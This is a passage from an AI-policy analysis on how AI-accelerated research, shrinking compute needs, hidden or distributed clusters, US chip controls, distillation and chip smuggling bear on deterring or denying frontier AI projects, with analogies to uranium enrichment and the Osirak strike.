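The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

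The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, because better methods are only one source of capability. Research labor is also only one input to better methods. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of that speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. That means roughly four to nine times as much labor, and perhaps ten times once the easier discoveries are gone. Anthropic's staff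 informally report a 12-fold speedup.

If a project's methods had been improving 3× a year, progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast would improve them 16× to 27× a year. At that pace, losing 90 percent of its compute with no replacements would set the project back only eight to ten months. But the project is unlikely to keep up that pace after losing that much compute.

Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would be more effective than METR's figure suggests. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but companies also use chips for research, and a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. An attack would have a similar effect to a limit on research compute, because it would take away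 chips that have contributed to the acceleration.

### Choosing better experiments

AI researchers could partly offset a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. In each attempt, an AI model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coding agent ran all the experiments, using up to 40 hours on a single H100 per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

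The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as those experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores have improved at the same slower rate throughout.

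Taken at face value, a 2.3-fold gain would turn a tenfold loss of experimental compute into about a fourfold loss, but the comparison is generous to AI. The experiments ran one after another on one chip, so the result shows that a model can save time on the same hardware, not that the work needs less hardware. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, and the researchers didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving. Most importantly for a project short of chips, the 40 hours excluded the compute used to run the AI model itself.

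### AI researchers run on the compute under attack

A missile strike on a data center can stop AI researchers from working because they need chips to run, though human researchers can still think. The more of its research a project has automated, the more research capacity it loses with its compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI systems writing code had grown 100-fold in six months, so this dependence on compute is growing quickly.

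The model Tadepalli uses gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. Suppose a project's human staff alone would make its methods three times as efficient each year, and AI multiplies its research labor tenfold, which is Cotra's rough figure for Anthropic. People then supply one unit of labor and AI supplies nine. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the project's chips, it is left with one unit of human labor, 0.9 units of AI labor, and a tenth of its compute for experiments.

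| | People only | People and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain before the attack | 3× | 49× |
| Yearly gain after the attack | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| Share of research speed that survives | 35 percent | 14 percent |
| Setback if research kept its old speed | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| Setback with slower research | 5.9 years | 4.2 years |

These are illustrations, and 49× a year is faster than the evidence supports. But they show two effects of using AI systems as researchers. The AI systems help the project recover, so its setback is shorter than it would be with people alone. They also make the project's speed before the attack a very poor guide to its speed afterward. Someone who extrapolated from the earlier pace would expect a delay of seven months instead of four years.

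The project in the example does research about seven times more slowly after the attack, which is close to the sixfold slowdown estimated in *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*. If AI did all the research, labor and experimental compute would both fall tenfold, and so would the speed of progress. The project could reduce the slowdown by moving chips from serving customers to research, as in the earlier examples of pooling.

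### What a strike cannot destroy

An attack slows the discovery of new methods, but it doesn't erase the methods a project already knows. All 36 methods in Barnett's catalog are in published papers. The project's private methods and its records of failed experiments survive if someone has kept a copy, and the records spare it from repeating those experiments. Its algorithmic efficiency therefore continues to rise from its level on the day of the attack, but more slowly.

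If a project's model files survive, its AI researchers remain as skilled as before, but the number of copies it can run depends on its remaining chips.

An attack on one project also doesn't stop research elsewhere. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 methods that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. If a project developed the same share of its methods itself, and an attack slowed that research to 35 percent of its previous pace, the project's overall rate of improvement would fall by only about a fifth. If methods were improving 3× a year before the attack and the project got no new chips, the setback would be 2.6 years instead of 5.9.

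That is probably too short for a project at the frontier. Such a project would have fewer outsiders to learn from, since the leading companies keep many of their best methods secret, and it might need discoveries that nobody else has made. An attack on the factories that supply chips worldwide would also slow the outside research the project relied on.

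## When could a dangerous model be trained on hardware too small to find?

A state could probably hide a cluster of about 1,000 leading AI chips, and a training run that takes 100,000 chips today might fit on a cluster that size in one to four years. Nobody knows whether such a run would produce a dangerous model. Hidden projects would tend to trail projects with much larger clusters, so hiding is more useful for copying a capability than for reaching it first.

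### What makes large clusters visible

Much of the equipment that powers and cools a large cluster is visible from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds data centers using mostly public sources. In satellite images, its analysts look for cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, which together distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories.

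Satellites also show construction, from land clearing to the last roof. In the United States, developers normally need air quality permits for their generators, and many local governments post the documents online. The analysts estimate a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment, then use that to estimate how many chips it holds. Their power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

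Chip sales also leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. These records don't always show where the chips are, but they put an upper limit on how many a hidden project could have.

### How concentrated AI compute is

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The group estimates that the 99 sites now in its database, whose computing hardware can draw 15.7 gigawatts, hold 46 percent of global AI compute, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

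The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, can draw 1,246 megawatts and has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. The five largest sites together have the capacity of nearly 5 million H100s. China's sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The biggest sites are also getting easier to see. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 MW in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A project that needs one of these sites could not realistically hide it.

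### How quickly a training run could shrink

Suppose a training run needs 100,000 H100s today. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor *a* each year, and the run always takes the same number of days, the time until it fits on *N* chips is

*T* = ln(100,000 / *N*) / ln *a*

For 1,000 chips, the requirement has to fall 100-fold. At 3× a year, that takes 4.61 ÷ 1.10 = 4.2 years. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

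| Chips needed | Years at 3× a year | Years at 10× a year | Years at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

These figures hold only if small runs get the full benefit of every new method. The Transformer's advantage appears to shrink 2.6-fold with each tenfold cut in compute. If future methods lost as much, fitting the run on 1,000 chips would take methods worth 676× on the full cluster, not 100×. The wait would be 5.9 years if efficiency improved 3× a year, 2.8 years at 10× and 1.6 years at 60×. Gains from better data probably don't shrink this way, so the true wait may fall between these estimates and the earlier ones.

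The lower rows of the table deserve little trust because they extrapolate a few years of data across four or five orders of magnitude, and there must be some limit to how capable a model can become when trained on a single chip for a few months.

The wait also depends on how many chips the model would need today. The example applies to a model that somebody could already train, but ASI might need ten or a hundred times as many chips with current methods. Each extra factor of ten adds 2.1 years to the wait if algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, and one year if it grows 10×.

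Published proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements differ widely in the smallest cluster they would track. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only activities that use thousands of leading chips for several months, so a 1,000-chip cluster would be outside their scope. They suggest that a limit in the hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. They also warn that their methods may not work for smaller activities, which can get lost in the margin of error.

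Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and the lowest threshold was 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. Inspectors could enforce such a rule by tracking every chip, but not by looking for data centers.

### How small a cluster can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most clusters of about 10,000 H100s, but that detection gets much harder below that size.

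A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW but fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of many commercial buildings, and a site with 100 has no distinguishing features visible from outside.

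The direct evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes from a test of one automatic classifier for satellite images. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and the test shows what one analyst could do with public images. Intelligence agencies have better images, as well as informants and intercepted communications, so they can probably find smaller clusters. But nobody in the test was trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out that a determined state had hidden a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger size would be hard to conceal.

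Searching for smaller clusters also means checking many more places. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Even if analysts could check every site above 0.1 MW and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of them, they would have 100 to 300 false alarms, which is a serious problem if the next step is sabotage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power and infrared readings can't by themselves distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study gives the rate of false alarms for detecting training from power use.

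Most of this research concerns agreements in which the monitored country cooperates. Satellites work without its permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and electricity records have to come from its utilities. A state that relies on threats of sabotage would have little besides satellites and spies. As clusters shrink, it would probably lose the ability to find them sooner than treaty inspectors would.

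People may be easier to find than a small cluster. Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable AI, so a government might struggle to recruit many of the best into a secret program without anyone noticing. Three of the six ways Baker and colleagues list to verify compliance depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A project that needs less hardware doesn't necessarily leave less of this evidence. But such evidence would become less useful if AI systems took over most of the research, and a small project has fewer people who might talk.

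### Why lost visibility is hard to regain

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Continued algorithmic progress is in the worst category, "almost impossible". A government can confiscate chips or close a factory, but it can't make researchers everywhere forget a method.

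Barnett describes two ways this progress would undermine a limit on the size of training runs. In monitored data centers, developers could eventually train a dangerous model without exceeding the limit, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Elsewhere, clusters too small to be monitored would become powerful enough to train such a model. At the extreme, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough, and controlling compute would probably no longer be feasible. Even if efficiency improved 10× a year, a run that needs 100,000 H100s today wouldn't fit on one H100 for five years, and consumer chips are slower. Controls that depend on finding clusters would fail long before a single chip was enough.

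Algorithmic progress also makes untracked chips more dangerous. After excluding chips whose owners analysts have traced or probably could trace, Koopmanschap and Barten are left with roughly a million. Most of these are presumably in ordinary use by small buyers, but a million chips could form ten clusters of 100,000 or a thousand clusters of 1,000. As algorithms improve and a dangerous project needs fewer chips, a stock that could support only a few such projects today might support hundreds later without growing.

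For this reason, Barnett cares about the absolute number of untracked chips, not only their share of the total. The largest companies can own a growing share of the world's compute while the amount outside their data centers also grows. Barnett expects chips to keep spreading to more owners unless governments intervene, and thinks that losing the ability to track them would be difficult to reverse.

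Barnett doesn't say when control would fail, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. Governments might find out only after control had failed for good. The uncertainty also affects deterrence, because a government that can't tell what size of cluster is dangerous can't be sure which sites it needs to threaten.

### Training spread over several sites

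A cluster normally has to be in one place because its chips exchange large amounts of data after every training step. Researchers have reduced this traffic by letting each group of chips train on its own for many steps before the groups combine their results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an experiment in which a small model trained this way performed about as well as one trained normally, though its groups of chips communicated 500 times less often. A model seven times larger did somewhat worse, and both models were tiny by current standards.

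*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between training by a large company across several of its own data centers and training by many separate participants who pool their chips over the internet. The first is more relevant to a state that wants to hide a project, since the state could own all the sites.

Google has already trained its first Gemini models across several data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first. According to its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, training runs by internet volunteers and similar groups are growing about 20-fold a year. Such runs are technically feasible at the scale of the leading models, but their organizers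 are unlikely to gather that much compute this decade.

Scher and Thiergart compare one cluster of 100,000 H100s with 20 clusters of 5,000. Each smaller cluster would draw about 6 MW, less than the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of that size. Even if splitting the training run raised its cost by 30 percent, they think a state determined to violate an agreement could afford it.

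Better algorithms make it easier to split a training run across small sites. Once the compute requirement has fallen tenfold, a run that needed 20 sites of 5,000 chips each needs only two. That takes about two years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and one year if it improves 10×. Newer hardware also helps, because the work chips do per watt increases about 1.6-fold each year. In four years, a cluster with the performance of 1,000 H100s might draw less than a sixth of the power it would today.

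Spreading a run across many sites makes it harder to keep secret, though. The project still needs at least as many chips in total, and every extra site involves more staff and suppliers. If a rival had a 10 percent chance of discovering each of 20 sites, independently of the others, it would have an 88 percent chance of discovering at least one. Finding one site might reveal that a secret project existed, but destroying that site would remove only a twentieth of the compute.

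Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten find that tracking new chips remains feasible even as the cluster needed to train a dangerous model shrinks, but tracking can't locate chips that disappeared before it began.

### Seeing a data center without seeing its progress

Even a rival that could see every cluster might not know how close a project was to ASI. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold argues that MAIM's supporters rely too heavily on compute, chips and data centers as signs of progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much, and satellites can't detect them.

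Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers used much less infrastructure than American companies did for their leading models, and senior American officials said the result surprised them. R1 is good evidence that efficiency gains can escape notice, but weaker evidence that a small project could secretly take the lead, because it caught up with a kind of reasoning model that OpenAI had already released.

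Efficiency gains also let a data center become more capable without any visible change. If methods improve 3× a year, a cluster that looks the same in satellite images for two years can do nine times as much effective work by the end of that period. A government that set its red line at a fixed number of chips would be increasingly late to react.

Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. A government might attack a harmless project after seeing a rival stockpile chips for a national cloud service. Or it might miss a new model design and let a rival reach ASI unopposed. Arnold adds that a burst of progress could end before spies understood it, and that work spread over many laboratories would be harder to follow. Spying more aggressively could make both mistakes less likely, but the rival might see it as theft of AI secrets or preparation for an attack.

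Espionage, the first step in MAIM's escalation ladder, could fill some of these gaps. A spy with access to a company's internal messages could learn about its methods as well as its chips. But a rival has to know which organization to spy on, and a small secret project gives it less reason to look.

### Would a hidden project only follow?

The performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe suggests that new capabilities will still appear first in projects with huge, visible clusters. Scher and Thiergart conclude that watching the developers with the most compute may be enough for a policy that covers only the most capable models at any given time.

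A small project might fall further behind. Suppose the leading project trains on 100,000 H100s today and a hidden one has only 1,000. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, the hidden project matches today's leading model in two years. But if the leader's compute grows about 3.3× a year, as fast as the record for a single site, the leader will by then be training on the equivalent of nearly 1.1 million H100s. The hidden project would need three more years to match the leader's new model, so its lag would have grown from two years to three. At a catch-up rate of 3× a year, the lag would grow from 4.2 years to 6.4 over the same two years.

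This is reassuring for a state that fears a rival will secretly be first to ASI, but less so for capabilities that are dangerous no matter who gets them first. A model that helps its user build biological weapons is just as dangerous even if another country had a similar one two years earlier, though that country may have used the time to prepare defenses.

The reply also assumes that the leader keeps advancing, but MAIM is supposed to make every large, visible project stop short of ASI. If that works, the leaders stop advancing and hidden projects gain on them. In the example, if algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, the project with 1,000 chips would catch up after two years and could then try to go further.

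Going further would be much harder, because the project would then improve at closer to the frontier rate and would need chips for experiments as well as training. If it used nine times as much compute for experiments as for training, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, it would need to run its 1,000 chips for ten times as long or find ten times as many. With 10,000 chips in one place, it would again be large enough for satellites to find.

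## What have real attempts at denial shown?

American export controls have made AI chips scarce for Chinese developers, yet the best Chinese models have usually trailed the best American ones by only seven or eight months. Better methods are part of the reason. But Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, reportedly smuggled others, and trained on the answers of American models, so nobody knows how much of the progress came from efficiency alone. Attempts to deny countries nuclear weapons have a longer record. A more efficient way to enrich uranium made denial much harder, and the best-studied strike on a nuclear program, in Iraq, led the country to try harder to build a bomb.

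### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States began restricting China's access to AI chips in October 2022 and has since widened the controls, though not steadily. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes the main reversal. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied.

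The controls also had a large gap. They applied to the chips themselves, so a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent time on one in another country. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data center now needs a license if they know the data center will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China.

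The rule defines "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one. Providers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese models.

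China was short of compute well before this. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent, leaving roughly a fifth for everyone else. In the strike model discussed earlier, China has about 14 percent. Counting chips by location understates what Chinese companies could use, because a chip they rent in Malaysia counts as Malaysian.

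### DeepSeek's small training run

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is usually cited as evidence that good methods can make up for missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth as much as GPT-4's. DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well as Meta's largest Llama 3 model while using about a tenth of the training compute.

According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about two months. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the 2022 rules. The United States banned its sale to China a year later, but DeepSeek kept the ones it had. A cluster of that size would be hard for outsiders to find, although the count of 2,048 leaves out the chips DeepSeek used for experiments.

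Epoch AI's data also show how little the compute behind leading Chinese models grew over the following year:

| Model | Country | Version released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | US | April 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
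| DeepSeek-V3 (update) | China | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took only about a quarter more compute to train than DeepSeek-V3 but scored more than eight points higher. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. The extra compute can't explain much of that improvement, but better methods or distillation could.

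In an essay from early 2025, Epoch AI argued that DeepSeek-V3 was impressive but in line with the existing trend, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 3× a year. The arithmetic partly supports this. At that rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2024, close to what DeepSeek used. But DeepSeek-V3 was clearly better than GPT-4, so the true rate in this case was higher, as most newer catch-up estimates would suggest.

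According to the same essay, one reason DeepSeek's methods didn't close the gap with American companies is that American developers could use them too. DeepSeek published its main inventions, and they should also work in the largest training runs.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

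The most careful measurement from 2026 is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI estimated each model's ability *θ* and each benchmark task's difficulty *δ* together, taking the odds that a model succeeds at a task to be *e*^(*θ* − *δ*). On CAISI's scale, every 200 points of ability triples those odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times better odds on a typical task.

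On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag looked closer to two months. CAISI is not neutral either, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on, so its figure deserves more weight.

Press reports often give the gap between Chinese and US models as a percentage, which makes it look very small. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent for October. These are differences in test scores, which bunch together once most models get nearly everything right. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one math contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private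 test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

The gap is even larger in hacking. In July 2026, British and American government institutes published their assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A state worried about a rival's cyberweapons would care more about that result than about an average across school subjects.

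Even the lag in months depends on how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that companies release models at intervals, and a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. The lag therefore changes depending on whether the Chinese model is compared with the American model scoring just above it or the one just below. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

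Some observers think the gap between American and Chinese models began to widen in late 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates it at up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says it is growing from between three and six months to nine. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), notes that no Chinese model is now in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October, and a Kimi model that had ranked fourth dropped sharply under the new version. The gap may therefore have existed before the new tests revealed it. Qi at least partly agrees, because the new version gives more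 weight to long, difficult tasks.

### Distillation

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers owe much of their success to distillation. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026). The same month, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

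Chinese officials had already answered this charge in talks that July by defending distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since American developers distill too, usually from their own models. But that doesn't settle how much distillation helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

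The best evidence that distillation matters is that two Chinese developers slowed down after OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards against it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of those safeguards. It reports that Moonshot also slowed down, then turned to models from Google and Meta. A developer that loses access to one model can look for another to distill, as long as somebody offers a strong model to the public.

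Z.AI also released a stopgap, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times its size. If true, this is a small example of a shortage pushing a developer toward efficiency.

### Smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips

A small gap is weaker evidence of efficiency gains if the controls leaked, and they did. In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and of using others in Thailand. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If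 the accusations are right, China's best-known model of the summer relied partly on banned chips and on distillation from an American model, so it is poor evidence of what efficiency can achieve on its own.

Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, notes that Moonshot would have had to evade Chinese import controls as well as American export controls to get the chips. China's government has accepted some shortage of foreign chips, so the United States is responsible for only part of the scarcity.

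Renting chips was less clearly illegal than smuggling them. Kratsios called Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand a breach of the export rules, but Morrison Foerster describes the government's claims about past remote access as contestable. DeepSeek could also draw on stockpiled chips besides its H800s. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster of about 10,000 older A100s, which DeepSeek's parent company had built before the first controls.

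Moonshot seems to rely heavily on rented compute. People familiar with the company told reporters that if it lost all access to foreign compute, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Its next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI is less exposed because it has begun using its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips.

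The forecast comes from unnamed people, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to exaggerate the harm. Still, a six-month delay is believable. Under the setback formula, a project whose methods improve 3× a year would be set back six months if it lost 42 percent of its compute and got no replacements. At 10× a year, it would have to lose 68 percent.

### What the Chinese case says about efficiency

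The setback formula also gives a rough idea of how far behind China ought to be. Suppose Chinese developers have a tenth of the compute of American ones, both sides' compute grows fourfold a year, and both use equally good methods. The Chinese developers then reach each American result after

*T* = ln 10 / (ln *a* + ln 4)

years, where *a* is the catch-up rate. At 3× a year the lag is 11 months, and at 10× a year it is seven and a half. The measured lag is seven or eight months. If only growth in compute were helping the Chinese developers, it would be 20 months.

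That fits the erosion argument, but the calculation is somewhat circular, because the catch-up rate already includes gains from distillation and researchers estimated it partly from Chinese models. Nobody outside the companies knows the true ratio of compute. If Moonshot trained on far more foreign chips than the public figures suggest, better methods explain less of its success.

Chinese developers improved a lot in 2025 with roughly constant training compute, as one would expect if a project short of chips still benefits from better methods and data. The case is useful evidence about followers, but it offers very little evidence about a race to be first, since no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index. It also doesn't show that the controls failed. Without them, Chinese developers might have caught up completely or taken the lead, and there is no comparison case to test this.

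It also tests only partial denial, because until late 2026 Chinese developers could both get foreign chips and distill American models. Parekh observes that Washington and the American companies have now moved against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time. If the lag is still about eight months at the end of 2027, efficiency will deserve much more credit than it can get today. If the lag has grown to 18 months, these sources of access were probably a large part of why it had been shorter.

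Denying chips to a rival also gives it a reason to build its own supply, and if it succeeds, later controls will be less effective. Parekh describes Huawei, which makes AI chips, as increasingly central to Chinese AI, but this effect of the controls will take longer to judge.

### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb makers normally want about 90 percent. The first large American enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly faster. The plants were huge and used as much electricity as a city.

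A gas centrifuge instead spins the gas very fast, so that the heavier uranium drifts outward. According to the World Nuclear Association, diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit of separation work, and a modern centrifuge plant takes about 50. Enriching enough uranium for one simple bomb takes roughly 5,000 units. Spread over a year, that work draws an average of 1.4 megawatts with diffusion and 29 kilowatts with centrifuges. A load of 29 kilowatts is small enough to go unnoticed in the power use of an ordinary commercial building.

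In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, along with formerly secret American government studies. Kemp found that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could control, and that a secret plant would be extremely difficult to detect. Kemp concluded that policies built on withholding technology would matter less and less, and that governments would need to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

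This is the erosion argument applied to nuclear weapons, and the evidence for it is good. But a technology that can no longer be denied doesn't necessarily spread to everyone. The technology became easier to build and hide, yet most of the states that could have used it didn't, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. Treaties, alliances and inspections presumably helped, and many governments didn't want a bomb.

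### Strikes on Iraq and Iran

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start running. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to reconstruct what followed in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Before the attack, Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to make a bomb but had no real weapons program. The attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. It also forced Iraqi scientists to turn to uranium enrichment, which was harder and slower. Despite gross inefficiency, the program had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections after it ended the effort.

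The strike therefore destroyed a facility Iraq would have struggled to replace, but it also made Iraq want a bomb more. Estimates of a setback based on damage alone, such as the formulas for compute, leave out this second effect. Iraq also hid much of its work on electromagnetic enrichment, an old and wasteful method, so a program doesn't always need efficient technology to escape notice. By contrast, Syria is not known to have started again after Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007.

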